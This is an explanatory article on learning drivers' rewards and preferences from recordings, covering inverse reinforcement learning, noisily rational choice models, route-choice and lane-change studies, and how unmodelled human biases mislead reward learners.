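# Modelling human decision-making in driving: why complex human choices make reward learning hard

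## Learning from drivers: demonstrations, preferences and models of behaviour

Engineers who build automated cars use records of human driving to work out how people drive and what they are trying to achieve. The field draws on machine learning, economics and psychology, and much of it concerns small decisions. For example, a driver waits at the end of a side road while a car approaches on the main road, about five seconds away. The driver looks, hesitates and pulls out, and the other car slows a little.

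A machine watching could record the length of the gap, the pause and the paths of both cars, but not what the driver wanted. The driver may have been late for work and content to make someone else brake, or may have misjudged the other car's speed and got a fright. The recording would be the same in both cases. It is evidence that people accept gaps of five seconds if the driver was content, but otherwise it is evidence of a mistake that a car copying the driver would repeat.

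### Why good driving is hard to write down

Researchers study drivers because nobody can state good driving as a formula. Such a formula would be a reward function, which scores situations or actions by how good they are. The car's planner, the software that chooses its path, would then look for the drive whose scores add up to the highest total.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a reward function for highway driving would have to balance: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Although they could drive, they did not believe they could state the weights with any confidence. They added that the true reward might be something like the driver's "personal happiness", which a computer cannot use until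 someone expresses it in terms of positions and speeds. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the right weights also vary with the region, the weather and the type of road.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions with hand-written weights from published work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. For nine of these functions, they could compare the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked, and seven gave the crashing car the higher score.

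They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored it below a parked car. Suppose a completed trip of 10 kilometres scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −200. Two completed trips then cancel one crash, so a car that crashes on every third trip, or once in 25 kilometres, scores the same as a parked one. To lower that limit to one crash in a million kilometres, the designer would have to make the penalty for a crash about 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip. Under all nine functions, a car could crash more often than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, and still score at least as well as a parked car.

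These were research prototypes from 2021 or earlier, and one was for a racing video game, so the result is not evidence about cars now on the road. It does suggest that intuition is a poor guide to setting the weights. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the weights by trial and error until the driving looked right.

### Copying, inferring and asking

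The usual alternative starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person driving, used as examples to learn from. In imitation learning, engineers train a model to do what the demonstrator did, without working out why. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the simplest version, behaviour cloning. The input is a long list of pairs, each holding a situation and the action the driver took in it. Training adjusts the model until its actions come close to the driver's. The output is a policy, a rule that leads from situations to actions, and no reward function appears anywhere. (A cloned policy can go wrong once the car strays into situations that the recordings never covered.)

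Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the reward function that best explains the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng preferred this to copying the driver's path because traffic is different on every drive, so a copied path is soon useless, while a correct account of the driver's trade-offs would carry over to new traffic. The method also needs a list of features that might matter to the driver, such as speed or distance to the car ahead, and an account of how the driver's wants lead to actions.

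Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also apply the word "planner" to people, meaning whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and limits. Engineers can read the code of a car's planner, but they have to guess how a driver's works.

Preference data are people's comparisons or ratings of drives, not recordings of their own driving. A viewer might watch two clips of a car leaving a side road and pick the better one. The engineer fits a reward function to many such answers, so this method produces the same kind of output as inverse reinforcement learning. Viewers do not need to be able to drive the way they prefer.

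Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one can treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options, and each choice as evidence about the reward. A comparison shows both options on the screen, but a demonstration is a choice from every drive the person could have made, and nobody observes that set. Jeon and colleagues warn that an engineer who gets the set wrong may infer the wrong reward. For example, the driver at the side road could have edged forward for a better view. If the driver never considered this, the decision to pull out is not evidence that the driver dislikes edging forward, but an engineer who included edging forward in the set would treat it as evidence.

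### Predicting, simulating and deciding

Researchers model drivers for at least three purposes, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public traffic simulation contest run by the robotaxi company Waymo, compares these purposes. In open-loop testing, researchers compare the model's output with a recording. In closed-loop testing, they let the model act, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

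| Purpose | Output | Usual test | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting other drivers | Likely paths of the surrounding cars | Open-loop | Close to the real path, with the plausible alternatives covered |
| Simulating traffic | A whole scene, moment by moment | Closed-loop | The same spread of behaviour as in real traffic |
| Deciding how an automated car drives | A path or controls for one car | Closed-loop | Safety, comfort and progress |

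An automated car on a main road needs to predict that a driver may pull out of a side road far too late. A simulated town should include such drivers in about the same proportion as real towns. An automated car waiting at the side road should not drive like that at all. Only deciding how the automated car should drive requires a view of what good driving is, so a model can be excellent at prediction or simulation without one.

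Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, connected several prediction models to two planners in simulation and found that more accurate predictions did not always give better driving. In some cases, a model with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the full-sized one or better. Driving quality also depended on whether the predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next, which standard accuracy scores do not measure. One weakness of the test was that the surrounding cars replayed recordings and could not react. Montali and colleagues note that replayed cars look much more aggressive than real ones because they never give way, while cars that follow simple hand-written rules are too accommodating.

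The techniques are nevertheless converging. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMotion*, trained a single network for all three tasks and found that training on them together improved performance. But they got their best results by then tuning the network separately for each task.

### The noisily rational model

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference data both need a link between what people want and what they choose. The earliest work assumed that the demonstrator acted optimally. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the field soon moved to a looser assumption, on which several groups converged for different reasons: people choose better options more often, with random errors. This is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann rationality. If R(a) is the reward of action a, the probability that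 a person chooses a is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, including a itself. The shorthand is P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)). The number β, which is zero or more, expresses how consistently the person picks the better option.

With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βR(A)) leaves

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that economists call the same formula the multinomial logit when it is applied to larger sets of options. Researchers studying commuters' choice of route may therefore be fitting the same equation as researchers studying which clips viewers prefer.

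Suppose the reward for waiting at the side road is 1 higher than the reward for going. The driver then waits 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, and this share approaches 100% as β grows. Errors are most common when the two rewards are close. If waiting is better by only 0.1, a driver with β = 3 waits 57% of the time.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by deriving it from the assumption that a person gets, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available reward, while assuming as little else as possible. Researchers surely also use it because it is convenient. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the model remains standard in work on human feedback, where researchers usually treat β as a fixed number.

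Under this formula, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If a driver finds going and waiting equally good, each has a probability of one half. If the engineer then splits going into "go briskly" and "go gently", each with the same reward as waiting, the probability of going rises to two thirds, though nothing about the driver has changed. The probabilities therefore depend directly on the set of options behind a demonstration, which the engineer does not observe.

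β covers only a person's failure to act on their estimate of the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the formula to someone who is still finding out what is good, so it needs a separate term for that person's changing estimate. A new driver may pull out into a five-second gap because they think it is safe, while a practised driver may know better but pull out by mistake, and the model counts only the practised driver's slip as noise. Errors that lean consistently in one direction are a larger difficulty, and for reasons like this *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of human limits.

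### Reward scale and β

Choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the rewards, because the formula contains only their product. If waiting has a reward of 2, going has a reward of 1, and β is 1, the driver waits 73% of the time. If the rewards double to 4 and 2 and β halves to 0.5, the product of β and the difference in rewards is still 1, so the driver waits just as often. The same holds for every other choice, however many options there are. The second set of values describes a driver who cares twice as much about the outcome but is half as consistent, and no number of recorded choices can distinguish this driver from the first.

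Transport economists have long worked with this limitation. In the teaching note *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire explains that it is common to set the scale to 1 and estimate the weights with that value, but warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot reveal it. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in effect do the same for highway drivers by leaving β out of their formula, which amounts to setting β = 1. The ratios between a driver's weights are still meaningful under this convention, such as when the fitted weights make forcing another car to brake five times as bad as waiting a second longer. Comparing the size of weights between drivers is less safe, because a driver whose weights are all twice as large as another's may just be more consistent.

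β can be measured if the reward is already known. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a reward function, asked them to act or answer according to it, and found the β that best fitted the result. They could then use that β to learn an unknown reward. Their learner chose among a fixed set of candidate reward functions, so the rewards could not stretch freely to make up for a wrong β, and they found that assuming too high a value did more harm than assuming too low a one. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a driver slips once and takes an option that is worse by 1. Under the true reward function, that slip has a probability of 27% if β = 1 but about 1 in 22,000 if β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 will all but rule out the truth on the strength of one mistake. In recordings of ordinary traffic this calibration is not available, since nobody has told the drivers what to want.

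### What a recording leaves open

The trouble with β is a mild case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. Preferring simple explanations does not help much. If we take a sensible account of a driver, reverse the sign of the reward, and assume that the driver reliably does the opposite of what he or she wants, the new account fits every recording as well as the old one and is about as simple. Nobody believes the new account, but the reason to reject it has to come from outside the recordings.

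Behavioural driver models, a separate research tradition, could provide better assumptions. Psychologists and traffic researchers build these models from theory and experiments to describe how drivers perceive, decide and act. They usually aim to explain or reproduce behaviour, including its faults, and many of their models contain no reward function for a car to maximise. A typical subject is gap acceptance, the decision to go or wait when crossing or joining a stream of traffic. Some researchers model this decision as evidence accumulation, in which noisy evidence adds up over time until it reaches a boundary and triggers a decision. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a behavioural model needs to be accurate only where the outcome of an interaction depends on it. In simple car-following, a crude model may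 be enough for many purposes. But if the simulated car ahead never reacts late or brakes too hard, an automated car that relies on the model may not be defensive enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to experiments on drivers, since these too are observations of behaviour. The experiments are still useful if we accept some ordinary premises, such as that drivers would rather not crash. Given that premise, a measured delay in reacting looks like a limitation of the driver rather than a preference for braking late. It is an open question which premises engineers need to infer what drivers want from their choices. How far such inference can go is also open, and it differs between choosing a route, changing lanes and rating a clip.

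## Inferring what drivers want from their routes and lane changes

Choosing a route is one of the easier driving decisions to study, because a map shows the roads a driver could have taken and a GPS logger records the ones the driver took. Drivers often want something other than to arrive as soon as possible, though that is the obvious first guess. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, put the usual share at 40% to 60%.

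People also disagree about what matters more than travel time when choosing a route. Ziebart and colleagues showed 21 students a map with seven routes between two places they knew. At most eight students preferred the same route, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice depending on circumstances such as rush hour or fresh snow.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

To learn such preferences from behaviour, the same researchers gave GPS loggers to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for about three months, recording over 100,000 miles of driving. They matched the GPS traces to a map of more than 300,000 road segments, split them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and 7,403 for testing. They describe the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues,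 2008).

The method begins by turning each route into 22 numbers: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with a given number of lanes, plus a count of each kind of turn. The score of a route is a weighted sum of these features,

R(route) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₂f₂₂,

and the task is to find the weights. Abbeel and Ng had already proposed a criterion, which is that the model should match the drivers' feature counts. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should do the same, on average, over the same starts and destinations. But very different behaviour can produce the same counts. A model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that one drive in circles until it had covered 136 miles and 12 bridges.

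Ziebart and colleagues' answer was to pick, from all the probability distributions over routes that match the counts, the one that is most spread out. The measure of spread is entropy, −Σ P log P, where the sum runs over all routes. To maximise it, one attaches a multiplier to each feature's matching condition and sets the derivative to zero. This makes log P(route) equal to a weighted sum of the route's features minus a constant, and the multipliers are the weights. Hence

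P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Σ exp(R(other)),

which is the noisily rational formula with β = 1, summed over all the available routes.

The argument for it is different, though. Jeon and colleagues started from an assumption about the person choosing, whereas the entropy argument is that an observer should not assume more than the feature counts imply. That gives no reason to think drivers really choose this way.

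The last step is to find the weights that make the recorded routes as probable as possible. For each weight, the slope of the log-probability is the observed count of that feature minus the count the model predicts, so the algorithm raises the weights of features the model underpredicts and lowers the weights of those it overpredicts. Suppose two routes to the station differ only in that one has two extra left turns, and drivers take that one on 30% of trips. They then average 0.6 extra left turns per trip. With a weight of zero, the model splits the trips evenly and predicts 1.0. Lowering the weight to about −0.42 brings the prediction down to 0.6. The procedure is the same with 22 features, and because the problem is convex, the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one.

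A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination. For each road segment, it adds up the exponentiated scores of all the routes from there to the destination. In the taxi study, the researchers also saved time by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

Earlier models applied the exponential formula at each junction, not to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues criticised this using an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. Such a model gives those two routes 25% each and the third 50%, while theirs gives each a third. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the two routes overlap. If they separate only in the last hundred metres, most drivers would probably think of them as one route, so 50% for the third looks about right. Transport economists have worked on this overlap problem for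 decades, and according to Kim and colleagues it still affects models built on the exponential formula.

On the test trips, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's route. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 43% correct, the best junction-by-junction model 51%, and the maximum entropy model 53%. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a version of the maximum entropy model with more features reached 61%, compared with 44% for the fastest route. It included the time of day, traffic reports and a separate adjustable weight for every road segment. It also learned from 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the added features may not account for all of the improvement.

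In the same paper, Ziebart and colleagues compared the inferred reward with a simple form of behaviour cloning, a model that copies the turn drivers had most often taken at a junction on the way to the same part of town. The copying model got about 30% of routes right, fewer than the fastest-route rule. The best copying model predicted the next turn correctly 86% of the time, compared with 93% for the inferred reward. The copying model had too few past trips to most destinations to learn from, whereas the inferred reward applies to any destination on the map. I think this is the best evidence in the taxi work that the reward captured something general.

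### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to most of the world's roads. Their map had 200 million states, each a stretch of road. They trained on 110 million trips recorded over two weeks and held back later or earlier dates for testing. They divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward model for each in parallel, and joined the results. The final model took 1.4 years of GPU time.

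To save computation, Barnes and colleagues use an algorithm that considers all possible routes only for the first ten steps away from the recorded path and assumes the single best route after that. It was slightly more accurate than the full maximum entropy calculation (50.3% of routes against 50.1%). They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, carefully nearby and roughly further off, but such a small difference is weak evidence of how people plan.

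The existing method scored routes by predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched 42.8% of drivers' routes exactly, and the learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. An exact match is a strict test, since a route that differs by one side street counts as a failure. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) also mentions improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

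The results from nine test cities make it possible to see where the gain came from.

| How the model scores a route | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on general road features | 45.5% |
| A neural network using general road features | 46.3% |
| A learned adjustment for each road segment | 49.3% |
| The neural network plus the adjustments | 50.3% |

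General features such as distance, surface and speed limit add a few points. The adjustments alone, which assign a separate number to each road segment, can provide most of the improvement. Each number is useful for any trip that includes that segment, but it would not help with a new road.

A learned reward may not reflect a preference. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road anyway, and training gave it a large positive reward. This fixed the directions, but the reward compensated for an error in the map rather than reflecting any special liking for the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their learned rewards will not reflect what users really want.

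The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some were presumably following the app's directions, which reveals little about their own trade-offs. This makes the reward harder to interpret, but it probably did not inflate the reported gain, since drivers who followed directions would tend to match the old method's routes.

### Newer models of route choice

Google's model learns one reward per region, whereas Kim and colleagues model individual trips. Unlike Google's model, theirs places the randomness in how drivers perceive the road segments. A neural network takes facts about the driver, the trip and the traffic, and produces a perceived cost for each segment, with some random spread. The driver then takes the route with the lowest total perceived cost, without further error. Training adjusts the network until this route agrees with the recorded one. The model reproduced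 routes better than the standard route-choice models they compared it with, and it needs no list of alternative routes.

A perceived cost, however, combines how long the driver thinks a road takes with how much the driver likes it. If the model assigns ten minutes to a road that takes eight, the driver may believe that it takes ten, or may know that it takes eight and dislike it. A display with accurate travel times would change the driver's route only in the first case. Many different sets of costs also give the same route the lowest total cost. Kim and colleagues deal with this by penalising costs that stray far from average travel times, which keeps the numbers on a sensible scale. But the choice between explanations that fit equally well then depends on the penalty rather than the recordings.

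*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of this literature, gives a longer list of things that can end up in a learned reward. A driver who goes around a toll road may be sensitive to the price, but may also have a school run to finish, lack information or be avoiding a jam. The apparent detour may even be a gap in the GPS record. A sufficiently flexible reward function will fit all of these cases and represent each as a preference.

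### Five seconds on the highway

No map lists the paths a driver could take in a lane change, so researchers have to generate them. Huang and colleagues used recordings of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They assumed that a driver imagines several possible paths, judges each one and chooses among them as the noisily rational formula describes. For every five-second scene, they combined target speeds up to 5 metres per second above or below the current speed with staying in lane, moving left or moving right. They then generated a smooth curve to each target, which gave about 30 candidate paths.

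They then simulated what would happen on each candidate path. The surrounding cars kept to their recorded paths unless the driver's car came too close in front of them, in which case a standard car-following formula made them brake. The reward was a weighted sum of:

- speed;
- discomfort, measured by forward and sideways acceleration and by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes;
- risk to the front and to the rear;
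- collisions;
- the braking that the driver's move forces on others.

Front risk is e^(−h), where h is the time in seconds the car would need to reach the current position of the car ahead. The risk is 0.37 at one second and 0.05 at three. Huang and colleagues learned the weights by matching feature counts, as in the taxi study, but used the candidates in place of the full set of routes. They fixed only the collision weight, at −10, because this predicted better than learning it, so the model assumes that drivers dislike crashing instead of learning this from the data.

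Most of the drivers examined put a high weight on avoiding risk to the front and rear, while their weights on speed, comfort and forcing others to brake varied. One driver cared more about speed than comfort and was reluctant to slow other people down. The model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which is what the driver did. Another driver put comfort first, and the model gave an 88% probability to staying in lane, although the left lane was faster.

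Huang and colleagues measured how far the closest of the three most probable candidates ended from the driver's real position after five seconds. They call this distance "human likeness", although a smaller number is better. Across 100 cars, it averaged 2.07 metres when each driver had a personal reward function and 2.68 metres when all drivers shared one. The average was 4.50 metres for standard hand-written rules for following and changing lanes, and 4.99 metres for assuming constant speed. These two methods produced one prediction per scene, while the learned rewards were scored on the best of three, so the comparison favours the learned rewards.

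A bigger problem with the personal rewards is that their training and test data overlap. Each car was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut that time into 50 five-second clips, which must overlap heavily. They picked 35 clips at random for training and tested on the other 15, so a typical test clip shares most of its seconds with a training clip. Some of the advantage of personal rewards may come from having trained on nearly the same moments. A minute of driving also cannot show whether a preference lasts until the next day.

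The result on forced braking is more persuasive. Removing that feature raised the shared reward function's error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres. Drivers' choices evidently depend on how their moves affect other people, though the study does not model how drivers reason about each other.

### Many cost functions instead of one

One way to account for differences between drivers is to learn a distribution of cost functions (a cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed). Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, tried this on 270 recorded drives through two roundabouts, choosing drives with little interference from other cars. The cost functions used acceleration, jerk, and the gap between actual and desired speed as features. A single cost function predicted the drivers' positions with an average error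 of 9.91 metres. Sorting the drives into three clusters, each with its own cost function, reduced the error to 8.67 metres.

The most accurate version used no clusters. It fitted a separate cost function to each recorded drive, then averaged the cost functions of the 19 drives most similar to the new one. This reduced the error to 6.46 metres, and the result is reported for 19 drives because that number worked best. Ten students who watched videos also judged that the clusters matched recognisable driving styles, and that the drives simulated with several cost functions looked more like the real ones.

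In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) modelled a single driver with many cost functions. The driver followed another car through nine simulated scenarios, 30 times each, and the speeds differed noticeably between runs of the same scenario. Ozkan and colleagues fitted a cost function to every three-second segment, then fitted a probability distribution to all of these cost functions. Drives generated from this distribution had a typical speed error of 1.43 metres per second, compared with 1.88 for drives generated from one fixed cost function. The acceleration error was 0.56 metres per second squared, compared with 0.77.

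These are real gains in prediction, but the simulator study also shows how the method can mislead. The variation there was within one driver behind the same car, and it is hard to believe that the driver's preferences changed every three seconds. If the driver glances at the speedometer and brakes late, the cost function for that segment will imply that the driver does not mind being close to the car in front. This error is harmless in a traffic simulation, but an automated car that drew its goals from the same distribution would sometimes try to follow too closely.

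### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Abbeel and Ng proved that a model can earn the same total reward as a driver without learning the right weights, as long as it matches the driver's feature counts and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. This is reassuring for a car driving the same roads in the same traffic, but it also means that good performance there is weak evidence about the weights. If every wide road in a city is also fast, a driver who likes wide roads and a driver who likes fast ones leave the same recordings. Their routes differ only in a city with wide, slow roads.

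The tests differed in how far they went beyond the training data. The route models did well on new destinations, which is a modest form of generalisation. Google's regional models lost accuracy outside their own regions. Barnes and colleagues take this as a sign of local preferences, but local map errors and road conditions could have the same effect. The highway, roundabout and simulator models were all tested on the same stretch of road or the same scenarios they were trained on. Tran and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well learned rewards predict drivers' responses to an actual change, such as a new toll or a closed road. Testing this would be more useful than gaining another point of accuracy on ordinary days.

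Researchers also chose the features, and in the highway study they chose the candidate paths too. Huang and colleagues included no candidate in which a driver starts to change lanes, decides against it and returns. They also replaced each driver's recorded path with a smooth curve, because the real paths were too jittery to match the candidates, so the weights on comfort describe a smoothed version of the driving.

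These problems affect route choice less than lane changes. The road network determines the available routes, and most of what matters about a road is on the map or in the traffic data. A driver choosing a route has minutes to think, can try another one the next day, and does not need to predict what a particular driver nearby will do. A driver changing lanes has a second or two, sees some of the surrounding cars poorly, and depends on how their drivers react. The recorded path therefore reflects eyesight, reaction time and skill as well as preference, but these models can represent all of these factors only through the reward function.

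## A short-sighted driver mistaken for a rational one

Drivers often have to give something up now to be better off a few seconds later. Someone who wants to merge behind a slower car, for example, has to brake first. A driver who plans only a moment ahead may see no point in braking, and may swerve past the slower car instead. A reward-learning algorithm that assumes drivers plan well will infer that this driver cares a great deal about speed.

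Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such a mistake matters. They simulated their drivers because nobody knows a real driver's true reward function. Asking people does not solve this, because the researcher must then make an assumption about how accurately they report what they want. In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function, gives the driver a particular flaw, and checks whether a learner can recover the reward function from the driving alone.

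### Building a biased driver

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation to someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and s′ is a situation that may follow. P is the probability that the action leads to s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is what the best available action yields on average, counting the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows.

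A computer can solve the equation by setting all the values to zero and then repeatedly applying the right-hand side. The values cover one step of driving after the first pass, two steps after the second, and so on until they stop changing.

Changing one part of the equation at a time gives a range of flawed planners.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting driver |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Add random errors | Noisily rational |
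| Probabilities | Exaggerate the likeliest outcomes | Overestimates their control over events |
| Probabilities | Tilt towards good or bad outcomes | Optimistic or pessimistic |
| Reward | Compress large gains and losses, and reweight losses | Insensitive to scale, perhaps averse to losses |
| Sum of present and future reward | Move towards the maximum of the two | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
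| Discount, or number of passes | Reduce | Short-sighted |

Each change has an adjustable strength. For instance, Chan and colleagues exaggerate the most likely outcomes by raising every probability to some power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, a driver who has an 80% chance of completing a manoeuvre acts as if the chance were 94%.

### The merge

In the merging task, the driver wants to move into the right lane and drive at a speed of 1.2, in the simulator's units. Two cars in that lane are travelling at 0.8. The reward function penalises missing the target speed, straying from the middle of a lane and colliding. Chan and colleagues gave the speed penalty four possible weights (0.5, 1, 2 and 4) and kept the other weights fixed.

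The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carried out the first step, and planned again. The simulation advanced 0.1 seconds at a time, so if the planner used the same steps, even the most far-sighted driver looked less than a second ahead. The learner was given how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of the four weights applied.

The learner's score is its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true weight, averaged over trials. Lower scores are better. A learner that ignored the driving and gave each of the four weights a probability of 25% would score ln 4, or 1.386.

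| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars regardless of the weight on speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing about that weight. The short-sighted drivers also merged there when the weight was small, but when it was large enough, they went off the road to overtake the car in front.

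The learner would get these scores if it could tell only which of these two manoeuvres it had seen. If two of the weights lead to each manoeuvre, the learner always has two candidates left and scores ln 2, or 0.693. If only the largest weight leads off the road, the learner identifies that weight when it is the true one and otherwise has three candidates left, so its score averages ¾ ln 3, or 0.824. These figures match the results for three and five steps almost exactly.

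A planning flaw can therefore make driving more informative, as long as the learner models the flaw correctly. However, the drivers who revealed the most were the ones who left the road. Learning the weight is also unnecessary for a car that only repeats this merge, because a good planner chooses the same manoeuvre with any of the four weights. The weight matters when conditions change, for example if the cars in the right lane are further apart.

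Random errors can be informative for the same reason. A noisily rational driver pulls out more often as the advantage of doing so grows, whereas a perfectly rational one pulls out whenever there is any advantage. Chan and colleagues also tested small artificial problems with ten situations and two actions. With 30 observed steps, every type of flaw except the distorted reward had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Many other settings, especially the extreme ones, made it harder.

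They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. For driving, this would be safer in a simulator than on a motorway.

### A bias treated as noise

Chan and colleagues then gave the learner the standard noisily rational model instead of the correct one. This harmed the learner's inferences far more than changing from one flaw to another did. The learner could end up with worse inferences than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, the probabilities it started with.

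Evidence can leave a learner worse off by making it confident in the wrong answer. With four candidate weights, a uniform guess gives a log loss of 1.386, while assigning only 1% probability to the true weight gives 4.6. Random errors go in different directions and tend to cancel out over many observations, but a short-sighted driver makes the same error every time, so more recordings may only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong weight.

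In one of their examples, a simulated person on a small grid can walk to a nearby reward or to a larger one further away. The person looks at most four steps ahead and so never considers the distant reward. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the distant reward cannot be much better than the near one.

Steinhardt and Evans work through a similar case in an essay on misspecification. Alice has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would write it at once or not at all. After six days of delay, a learner that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the learner treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly its starting value. A learner that also allows for people overvaluing the present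 never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

A learner can also be wrong about a person's abilities, knowledge or plans. If it assumes a loaded van can accelerate like an empty one, it will infer that the driver enjoys pulling away slowly. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes the person already knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

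A model can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but slightly wrong details may do worse, so choosing the better predictor would mean choosing the wrong reward.

An approximate account of the flaw may be enough. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that used the noisily rational model. The same was true when the learner confused two kinds of short-sightedness: ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and giving later rewards gradually less weight. However, the learner needs a precise model to learn more from a flawed driver than from a perfect one.

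All of these people were simulated, and most of the tests used tiny artificial worlds. Each person had one flaw, from a list the researchers had written. A real driver may be short-sighted, optimistic and tired at once, and may have flaws that no one has listed.

### Three minutes in town, 33 seconds on the motorway

Real drivers do show a bias about how much time they save by going faster. Over 10 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 3 minutes, while speeding up from 100 to 110 km/h saves only about 33 seconds.

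Suppose a driver accepts the same extra fuel use and risk for either saving. A learner that assumes the driver knows the true savings will infer that the driver values a minute 5.5 times as much on the faster trip. But the driver would make the same choices if they valued time equally on both trips and wrongly believed that an extra 10 km/h always saves the same amount of time.

People do make errors of this kind. According to Stockholm University's research project page *Mental models of driving and speed*, Svenson's work in 1970 first revealed the time-saving bias, in which drivers overestimate the time they save by speeding up from an already high speed and underestimate the time they save by speeding up from a low one. The true saving over a distance D is D(1/v₁ − 1/v₂), where v₁ is the original speed and v₂ the higher one. Svenson found that people's judgements were closer to being proportional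 to (v₂ − v₁)/v₂.

That expression is 0.20 for the slower trip and 0.09 for the faster one, a ratio of 2.2 instead of the true 5.5. A driver who judges by Svenson's formula and accepts the same cost for both savings must still value time about 2.2 times as much on the faster trip. So an error of the typical size explains much of the apparent preference, but not all of it. An engineer can't separate error from preference without knowing how large this driver's error is, and the recorded speeds don't show that.

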